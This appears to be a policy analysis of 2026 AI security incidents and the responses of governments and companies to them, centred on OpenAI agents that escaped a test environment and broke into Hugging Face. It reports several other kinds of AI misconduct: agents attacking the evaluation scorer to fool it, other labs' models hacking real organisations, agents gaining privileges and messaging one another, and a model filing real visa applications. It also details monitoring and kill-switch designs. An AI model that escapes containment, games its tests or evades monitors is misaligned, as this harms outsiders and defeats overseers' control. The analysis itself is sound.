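The order is a level 2 response for AI companies because it binds federal agencies but is voluntary for developers. The law firm Lewis Brisbois still called it a notable departure for an administration that had revoked President Biden's AI order on its first day, and said the emergence of new frontier models was the catalyst.

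The testing scheme, the cooperation with industry and the better tools for defenders all resemble what Graham had asked for in December. The White House may have got them elsewhere, since many people had suggested similar things, but the resemblance fits Kingdon's model.

### Eighteen days offline

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department issued a binding ban, using export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. These were its newer Mythos 5 model and Fable 5, a version of that model already released with safeguards to stop ordinary users from reaching the hacking abilities. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company decided it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

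Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that officials acted after learning of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could give similar results. It objected to recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users for this reason, and warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. The company wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a statute with a fair and transparent process.

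Other people suspected a political motive. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, couldn't tell whether the ban was an attack on Anthropic or reflected an extreme concern for national security, but called it "cartoonish" either way. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, partly blamed Anthropic's publicity. He wrote that "eventually a government takes you at your word" if you keep describing your product as a munition.

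Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after they began, according to the *Washington Examiner*'s *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fable returned the next day with stronger safeguards. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for grading how serious a bypass is.

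The promises were only a level 2 response, but they may prove more important than the ban, a level 3 response, because they outlast it. The order had asked companies to share their models early on a voluntary basis, but four weeks later Anthropic agreed to do so to get its products back. The government also asked OpenAI to restrict its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first, DW reports.

### Why an ability moved the government further than real thefts

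| Event | Known harm | Highest government response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude espionage, disclosed November 2025 | Break-ins at a few of about 30 targets | 1: a House hearing |
| Mexican breaches, disclosed February 2026 | Theft of 150 gigabytes of government data | 1 at most: brief statements |
| JadePuffer, disclosed July 2026 | A ransomware attack | 0 |
| Mythos, announced April 2026 | None cited by officials | 2: voluntary early access for the government |
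| Way around Fable's safeguards, June 2026 | None cited by officials | 3: export controls |

In general, the less harm an event did, the more strongly governments responded. One reason is that the thefts happened to other people. Most of the known victims were in Mexico, and Anthropic did not name the organisations that the Chinese group had broken into. But Mythos found flaws in software that every American bank and government department uses, so the officials who heard about them were potential victims themselves. Bank regulators were also used to dealing with the risk of cyberattacks. They already made banks hold some capital against it, and they could arrange a meeting with the relevant chief executives within hours.

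It also mattered that harm from Mythos could still be prevented. By the time the public heard about the espionage and the Mexican thefts, the hackers had taken the data and the companies had banned their accounts. Officials could only try to catch the hackers, who were anonymous and probably abroad. Mythos was held by one American company that was willing to wait, which left time to repair software first. When officials later wanted to stop access to Fable, they could do it with a letter, much as Arizona had stopped Uber and California had stopped Cruise.

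Other explanations are possible. Officials may have taken Mythos seriously partly because they already knew about the espionage case, and the thefts may have had a delayed effect that is attributed to Mythos in the table. Mittelsteadt stresses presentation, since Anthropic made a major announcement about Mythos's hacking skills but left a security startup to publicise the Mexican case.

Hostility towards Anthropic could explain why the government chose such a harsh measure in June, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern well. The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back a model, and some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence at the April meeting as a sign that the concern was about the financial system and unrelated to the feud.

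A government that reacts to AI models' abilities depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it about them. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Klonick (2026) argues that AI companies' dramatic accounts of their own products steer regulators towards the wrong fixes. She would prefer duties that assume companies sometimes cut corners, such as mandatory incident reports and independent audits. She also cites the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that export controls already work as a "kill switch" for AI models, but with serious due-process problems. The June ban illustrates those problems, since Anthropic says the letter imposing it gave no details of the security concern.

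Neither federal action in June imposed a lasting, binding rule on AI companies. The export controls lasted less than three weeks, and Trump had weakened the executive order before he signed it.

### The PHP flaws

In April Anthropic had warned that other people would soon have models as good at finding flaws, and that the damage could be severe. By June, Kahn reports, it was arguing that rival models such as GPT-5.5 could already produce results like those from the Fable bypass. On October 21 the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let attackers run their own code on a website's server. This was a chance to see whether the damage Anthropic had warned about would follow.

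Kerner (2026), in *PHP2Shell explained*, describes a worldwide rush to install the fixes. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to October 17, four days before the fixes were released, and reports mass activity soon after the release. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. But late in the month, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that attackers had exploited the flaws without any wave of mass attacks. The two reports are compatible if most of the early activity was scans and failed attempts.

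The severe damage that Anthropic had warned of did not appear in those first days. This is only weak evidence that the company had exaggerated the danger, because the rush to install the fixes may have prevented much of the damage. Spies and thieves who had broken in would also have had good reason to stay hidden for at least a week. On November 23, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported a related flaw that gave attackers another chance, so late October was too early to declare the danger over.

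## The Hugging Face incident and who foresaw it

People directed the espionage campaign, the Mexican thefts and the JadePuffer attack, but nobody told an AI model to attack Hugging Face. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, each a running copy of a model with its own task, left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to gain an advantage on an evaluation of their hacking skills.

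### From intrusion to admission

The attack lasted from July 9 to July 13, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). On July 16 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know which model was behind it.

OpenAI didn't know either. It contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected its own data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Two days later, an internal alert led OpenAI's staff to the company's own agents. The staff confirmed the connection on July 20, and OpenAI admitted responsibility the next day.

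OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026) gives the final account of the harm. The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets it hosts. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions the company recorded had failed.

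The first reports got several things wrong:

- **Scale.** People initially thought that one or two agents were responsible. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations that investigated at OpenAI's request, found that about 700 had taken part. OpenAI confirmed the figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).
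- **Motive.** In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had wanted the test's solutions. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer didn't make the check that worried them, so the attack gained them nothing.
- **Data.** OpenAI also said that the solutions came from Hugging Face's "production database". The agents never reached the main one, according to SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*, but they did get into an internal database with five datasets that seemed related to the test or a similar one. The only customer records they read there were technical details of searches.
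- **Other victims.** Early reports said the agents had also accessed the systems of Modal Labs, a cloud company. They had in fact broken into an application that one of Modal's customers was running. OpenAI counted four accounts on four other services that the agents had used during the incident.

The more capable of the two models OpenAI named did most of the hacking. OpenAI had also described it as "pre-release", which made it sound like a coming product. A week later, OpenAI explained that the model was a research prototype the company had never planned to release.

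### It was not the first

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and other disclosures followed. The table draws mainly on the Associated Press's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026), which runs to the end of September.

| Made public | Company | What its models did | When they did it |
|---|---|---|---|
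| July 30 | Anthropic | Hacked three organisations during tests | From April |
| August 5 | Meta | Hacked another company during a test | Not stated |
| September 18 | Google | Hacked three companies during tests | May |
| September 24 | OpenAI | Entered an Australian government portal for health statistics | June 18 |
| September 25 | OpenAI | Used the websites of US agencies in unexpected ways | Not stated |

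Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. The Center for AI Safety adds that one of the models planted malicious code in a software repository and tried to access money it wasn't authorized to use. The Australian portal held only aggregate figures. OpenAI found no sign of a breach at the US agencies, but on the same day the research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried, and failed, to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office.

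At least three of these cases came before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI called that attack unprecedented, which may be true of its scale, but AI models had been breaking into outside organisations during tests since the spring. Anyone who predicted in March that this would happen by June would have been right but unable to show it.

The companies did not volunteer all of this. Google confirmed its three cases after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Australia's prime minister announced the intrusion there himself, three months after it happened, and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. The companies' failures were also not all independent. Meta's incident and Google's occurred in tests run by the same startup, Irregular, whose spokesperson linked Meta's case to a problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. METR's wider count is more informative, with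 44 documented incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### A forecast or a general warning?

When Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting, it still assumed that an unknown attacker had chosen a model and directed it. That scenario had already happened in the espionage campaign. The July incident was different, and a forecast of it needs three elements: an AI system attacks an outside organisation, it does so without being told to, and it does so to complete a task it had been given. A warning that AI might one day escape human control is too general to count.

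The best match is a scenario that Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, posted on the forum LessWrong in late 2025. In Herd (2025), *A country of alien idiots in a datacenter*, companies deploy large numbers of useful but unreliable AI agents. The agents have to choose their own subgoals, and "Alarming, apparently misaligned goals like hacking, stealing, and manipulation are sometimes chosen." Herd added that these would be "sensible ways of achieving their user-defined goals" if the agents were competent enough to get away with them. He expected people to argue over whether such cases were true misalignment or user error, as they did in July.

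He was wrong about the setting. His agents are office assistants and companions that blunder in public, but the model that did most of the hacking was an unreleased prototype that found software flaws nobody knew about.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, comes closer on that point. In it, the safety team at a fictional American company discovers in January 2027 that an unreleased model could escape, hack into servers and copy itself onto them. The team has no evidence that the model would do this.

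| | Date | Which AI | What it does | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | January 2027 | An unreleased model at a leading US company | Is able to escape and copy itself, but doesn't | Survival, if it wanted that |
| Herd | No date | Assistants in everyday use | Hacks, steals and manipulates | To complete its task |
| Actual incident | July 2026 | Mainly an unreleased model at OpenAI | Breaks into Hugging Face | To do better on a test |

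*AI 2027* got the kind of company and model right and was about six months late, while Herd got the behaviour and the reason right. Neither described an attack on another company in the middle of a test. Herd also mentions Rogue Replication, a variant of *AI 2027* in which AI agents survive and multiply on the internet by themselves, but OpenAI's agents did not do that.

*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), from March 2026, resembles the incident in a different way. It describes systems that are slightly better than people at relevant work and pursue bad goals by recognisably dangerous means, while developers and governments still fail to respond adequately. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet in late May, and a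 June alert did not stop the evaluation. But the paper's scenario ends in disaster, and OpenAI's agents came nowhere near causing one.

Herd gave no date or probability, so it is unclear how likely he thought such an incident was. He also wrote that he expected the scenario to be wrong in many ways. A fair score would count its other predictions too, including AI companions built to profess hatred of humanity for clicks and a Hollywood rush to make films about misaligned AI.

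Two LessWrong users disagreed about whether anyone else had made a comparable forecast. One wrote that the incident had been so easy to predict that it barely produced a reaction. The other asked to see a prediction made in advance and said that Herd's was the only one they knew of. The first conceded that they had not registered one, but pointed to two precedents. Anthropic's Mythos had escaped from a restricted environment in April, although testers had asked it to try. A month before the incident, METR had found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model OpenAI named, cheated on tests more often than any model it had measured. The first user argued that it was only a matter of time before a model was both able to escape and inclined to cheat. The second replied that this was easy to say in retrospect and suggested predicting the next embarrassment instead, and the first promised a list.

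The precedents show that a careful reader could have foreseen the incident in June, but not that anyone did. The promise of a list answered the challenge better than the precedents did. Yudkowsky and Soares also have some claim to a forecast, because in 2025 they took it for granted that AIs would make more serious attempts to escape.

People who had thought about AI risk for years reacted very differently, and some who had expected trouble of some kind were evidently still surprised by the details. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally". Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, couldn't understand this, since Altman knew the literature and should have fully expected such an event. But Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack for METR and knows that literature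 at least as well, admitted she was surprised in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and warned that it might be the last major warning shot.

### Lost control, poor containment or a show of strength

People who accept the same facts still disagree about what the incident was evidence of, and they want different policies as a result.

Marius Hobbhahn and Peter Wallich, the two safety experts quoted earlier, treated the incident as a sign that developers could lose control of AI. The Center for AI Safety argues that agents that pursue goals with determination will sometimes use means nobody intended, and that computer security strong enough to contain them will probably take years to build. AI is improving much faster than that, the center says, so more models will escape unless developers slow down. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI goes further and wants an international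 ban on developing superintelligence.

The agents' recorded reasoning gives this view some support, because it shows that ignorance of the rules cannot be the whole explanation. One agent noted that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack went ahead. Others called it unethical and refused to take part.

It is harder to say what the incident shows about alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, suspected in July that some of the models had received no alignment training. If so, the incident could not show that such training fails, and Shlegeris worried that people who claimed it did would look foolish later. OpenAI's August report identified a more specific problem with its training, which had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

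The small amount of damage reassured some people. Alexander took the economist Tyler Cowen to be arguing that the danger now looked less serious, and compared this to relaxing because the first bomb dropped on Pearl Harbor hit an empty part of a ship. Alexander is right that we can't infer much from one mild case about how bad later ones could be. But this case, like the other disclosures, is some evidence that such incidents are often mild.

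Many security specialists blamed the people running the test. Dan Guido, of the security company Trail of Bits, called the incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Klonick agrees, and writes that the models escaped "because someone left the door open". Besides the incident reports and audits mentioned earlier, she wants security standards for companies' internal tests and liability for harm to outsiders. Most existing and proposed AI rules don't apply to models that a company uses only internally. The Next Web reports that even Europe's reporting rules may not cover the prototype that did most of the work.

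OpenAI's own findings support much of this. The company had not applied the safeguards it uses for its public products. When it later ran the same evaluation with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some tests. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had improved the system with hindsight.

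Klonick's image of an open door goes too far, however. She wrote four weeks before the full reports appeared. The environment was closed, and OpenAI had tested it beforehand. The agents got out by combining flaws that nobody had known about, and nobody was watching for an escape.

The computer scientist Cal Newport also tried to play the incident down. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* (2026), he explained that an agent "swarm" is usually just a way of splitting a job into smaller prompts. On September 1 he added a note that this described ordinary coding tools and gave the wrong impression of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had meant most of its agents to work separately, but they had worked together anyway.

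Other people were mainly impressed. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously!" In its first statement, OpenAI stressed its models' "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited defenders to apply for access to them. If the incident was mainly a display of what AI can do, the obvious policy is to give defenders the best models quickly. Hugging Face had a practical reason to want this, because when it tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, their safeguards blocked much of the work. It used an open-weight Chinese model instead, which anybody can download and run.

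Both companies benefit from this interpretation. Klonick says OpenAI's apology doubled as an advertisement shortly before the company sells shares to the public. Alexander doubts that OpenAI saw the incident as good publicity, because it paused some of its training afterwards, which was a real sacrifice. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and Delangue shared posts crediting the Chinese model with a heroic defence. According to Alexander, the model only examined the records afterwards and did not identify the culprit.

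The other companies' cases fit the containment explanation better than OpenAI's does. Anthropic's testers had given its models a fictional scenario and told them to break into another machine, and the models attacked real organisations instead. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" that had given its model internet access. Those models did roughly what the testers had asked, but to the wrong targets, so properly sealed tests would have prevented the harm. OpenAI's agents attacked a company that had no part in their task. A sealed test would have stopped them too, but they would still have been willing to attack.

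A slowdown, stricter testing rules and better tools for defenders are partly compatible, but they conflict over open-weight models. These models help defenders whom commercial safeguards would block, but developers can't recall them once people have downloaded them. That same week, members of Congress proposed a legal duty to be able to shut models down. It would have done little here without better monitoring, because OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time but didn't know for a week after the break-in that they were the attackers.

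## What governments and companies did after the Hugging Face incident

The shutdown bill came two days after OpenAI's admission, and many other responses followed. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* describes a "policy and regulatory whirlwind" and warns that much of it may be activity without progress. The table sorts the main responses up to early December 2026 by response level.

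| Level | Response | Date | Evidence that the incident caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two House members introduce a bill on shutting down AI systems | July 23 | Weak, as the draft is older than the disclosure |
| 1 | Fifteen state attorneys general write to OpenAI | August 3 | Strong |
| 1 | Alabama and California subpoena OpenAI | August 20 and September 30 | Strong |
| 1 | The EU demands information from OpenAI and Anthropic | Public by October 14 | Strong, though Anthropic's own cases also counted |
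| 2 | OpenAI halts some training and adds safeguards | July and August | Strong, though a new model's hacking ability also counted |
| 2 | OpenAI halts training again | September 20 to October 1 | Weak, as a later escape set it off |
| 2 | Six companies sign an accord with the White House | September 29 | Partial, as several other alarms came in between |
| 2 | US agencies publish voluntary practices for AI incidents | Mid-October | Partial, for the same reason |
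| 3 | Eight states sue OpenAI | October 14 | Weak, as the intrusion is a small part of their case |
| 4 | California enacts two laws on AI auditing | By mid-September | None |

The level 4 entry is the least connected to the incident. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). Under SB 813, a state agency will approve independent organisations to assess new frontier models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Their main deadlines are in 2028 and 2029. Legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025, so the incident can at most have helped them through the last few weeks of the legislative process.

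### Why California's reporting law did not apply

California already had a law on serious AI incidents. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the largest developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The statute recognises four kinds of incident:

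1. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, leads to death or injury.
2. A developer's loss of control over a model causes death or injury.
3. A catastrophic risk, one above the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion described earlier, comes about and does harm.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to draw out that behaviour.

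Nobody was hurt in July and the damage was small, so only the fourth kind of incident in California's law could apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. A lawyer could dispute that, because the exclusion covers tests designed to draw out deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to draw out hacking. OpenAI could still have argued that the attack did not materially raise the risk of a disaster on the scale the law describes. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the law's definition.

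Even a reportable incident might have stayed secret, because companies report to the state, not the public. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers it a strong law but that the work isn't finished. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's first bill, and Wiener softened SB 53 to overcome industry objections.

The next state laws, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, have the same gap. Both take effect at the start of 2027 and shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Fischer and Presta point out that both laws keep essentially the same definition of an incident, so a repeat of the July attack in 2027 would probably go unreported under all three laws.

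### Investigations

State attorneys general could act without SB 53 because they also enforce general consumer protection and privacy laws. On August 3, fifteen of them asked OpenAI to preserve all its records of the incident and wrote that the company "may have violated State and federal law". Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on August 20. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in early September and issued a subpoena on September 30. Dempsey notes that by then Bonta was investigating "incidents", in the plural.

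The Federal Trade Commission also began an inquiry that summer. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer-protection violations, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Sam Altman about a planned subcommittee investigation, called OpenAI's conduct "reckless" and gave the company until October 1 to answer 16 questions.

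A subpoena is binding, but it only obliges a company to hand over information, so these are all level 1 responses. It isn't clear how far these responses can go. Fischer and Presta explain that the main federal law against hacking requires proof that the attacker intentionally broke in, and that an AI system acting by itself leaves no obvious person to charge. Consumer-protection law avoids that problem, but an attorney general would have to connect an attack on a company to deception or harm suffered by consumers.

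The European Union has the most direct powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office. The office has been able to enforce the rules on those models since August, a few weeks after the attack. OpenAI reported the incident. The office decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, announced the requests at a summit in Dublin in October.

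Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that it did, but that developers might not have to report future incidents. Fischer and Presta are less sure that even this one had to be reported, because the Act's definition of a reportable incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious damage to property. The Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding.

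On December 6, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. A fine would be the first level 3 response aimed mainly at these intrusions.

After discovering the separate intrusion into Australia's health-statistics portal, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government, then emailed an inbox for general enquiries, according to Fischer and Presta. The company later apologised and accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. In August the Center for AI Safety noted a report by the British government's AI Security Institute that agents had also taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during the institute's cyber tests. These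 reports gave governments more evidence but put no new obligations on developers.

### Congress

The best-known bill associated with the incident, the AI Kill Switch Act, would not have applied to it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, which could order them to slow a system or shut it down. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day.

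However, an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face intrusion meets neither condition, because OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and the prototype that did most of the hacking was never on sale. The draft predates the disclosure, but the sponsors cited the intrusion when they introduced the bill and still left the testing exemption in.

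The other early bills also began before the incident. Representative Nathaniel Moran had introduced a bill on incident reporting in late June. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan based their FRONTIER Act on a draft they had published that month. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* quotes Trahan calling the attack "the latest preview of the catastrophic risk" that AI could pose without federal standards. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits, transparency and incident reports, which would have loosened the rules in some states.

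By September, several senators also had proposals. John Kennedy wanted an AI kill switch, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Hawley had a safety bill. None of the proposals had a date for a vote, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) partly attributed the lack of consensus to President Trump's opposition to regulation. On September 16, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, correctly wrote that the window for AI safety legislation before the midterm elections was "essentially shut".

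The bill that seemed to have the best chance that month owed more to a researcher's resignation than to the intrusion. LaCasse relays a report that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. Sources close to the talks said the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction. The summer's incidents may still have contributed, since senators might have taken his warning less seriously without them, but two months of news about rogue agents had not by itself led these three senators to negotiate.

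Three stronger bills had been proposed by December 4. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a shared plan in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee tests of advanced models and could block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing a model |
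| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government testers work inside AI companies |

None of the three would override stronger state laws. Trahan had dropped the override of state laws from the FRONTIER Act in a summary published on November 19, but Obernolte had not joined the revised version. Lieu was also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

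The SAFE AI Act fits the July incident much better than the Kill Switch Act does. It would require tests before a company uses a model internally, make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against outsiders, and let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve. Hashim considers it the strongest of the three, but notes that most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months, a long time at the current speed of AI development.

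All these bills remain at level 1. Lieu wants Congress to pass his in the "lame duck" session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress. In January he will join the Democratic leadership in the House, which his party will control. Democrats have discussed setting up a select committee on AI with subpoena power. The policy window in Congress could therefore reopen in 2027, within the two years allowed for judging this incident.

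### The White House

The administration's first move after the incident was to brief AI companies on August 4 about its finished scheme for voluntary tests of new models. This was planned before the incident, as the June executive order had given agencies 60 days to set up the tests. Officials kept the details secret, and groups from both left and right pressed for their release.

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising four layers of controls and audits. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI in general.) This was a larger change, a level 2 response, and it let Trump address AI safety without supporting regulation. The accord cannot be attributed to the Hugging Face incident alone, because in the ten weeks after OpenAI's admission, Coxon had also resigned, Anthropic, Meta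 and Google had made their disclosures, and a second escape had occurred at OpenAI.

In early October, Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) traces the task force's first demand to a disclosure by Anthropic. One of the company's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The task force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, then asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a way for them to do so. However, Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no federal law clearly required companies to report breakouts.

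The day after Michael's appointment, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling such incidents during training and testing. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that defeat the limits its operator has set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The Hugging Face attack easily meets this definition, but it does not easily meet the one in SB 53.

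According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages for one another since May, and some gained administrator privileges inside the company. On July 4, a change the agents made caused an outage. OpenAI revoked the privileges, patched the system and continued training. Five days later, the agents began their attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had reported the outage to federal agencies, the agencies would have had a warning before any outsider was harmed, although they might not have understood it in time.

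The practices also cover near misses and include preserving logs and finding the cause of a failure before restarting a system. Hoefer argues that companies have a reason to leave some of what they know out of their reports, because a frank account of what went wrong and who knew about it helps engineers prevent the next incident but also helps anyone who wants to sue.

The accord got its first deadlines in December. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the task force told signatories to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The deadlines are public, so it is easy to see who has missed one, but the commitments are still voluntary.

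### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI changed its practices faster than any government changed its rules. Its fullest account of the first changes is *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026. Immediately after the incident, the company stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then restarted this work one task at a time as it made each task safer.

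For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) on the latest models it intended to release. The statement gives no dates for this pause, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on July 30 that Altman had said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training. Altman may have meant the emergency stop that came first. If he meant the two-week pause, it began between July 20, when staff confirmed that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and July 30, and it ended by mid-August.

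OpenAI slowed down partly because of the Hugging Face incident and partly because it had early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, could reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. On August 18, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold and many tasks involving Astra had not resumed. By November 17, the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it second among all models.

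The most expensive new safeguard is monitoring. OpenAI had previously focused on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, which left some work with tools unmonitored. The new system works in stages:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, that it produces.
2. Automated investigators examine anything suspicious, including the model's actions and the reasoning it has written down.
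3. The system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of flagging a concern.
4. Staff have another 30 minutes to show that a serious alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. But the models' written reasoning may not be reliable evidence. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, including some by Anthropic, showing that it doesn't always reflect a model's real aims. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company trains its models in a way that should minimise the chance that they learn to hide those aims.

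The new system had a real test on September 20, when an agent that was supposed to search an offline copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and contacted a public chatbot. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 (*Beijing Business Today*), in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), reports that the monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that reviewers received it three minutes later. Detection was much faster than in July, when OpenAI took days to discover what its agents were doing, but containment had failed again. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch did not work.

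OpenAI stopped that training run first. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to a company report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, gives September 20 to October 1 as the dates of the whole pause. Frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

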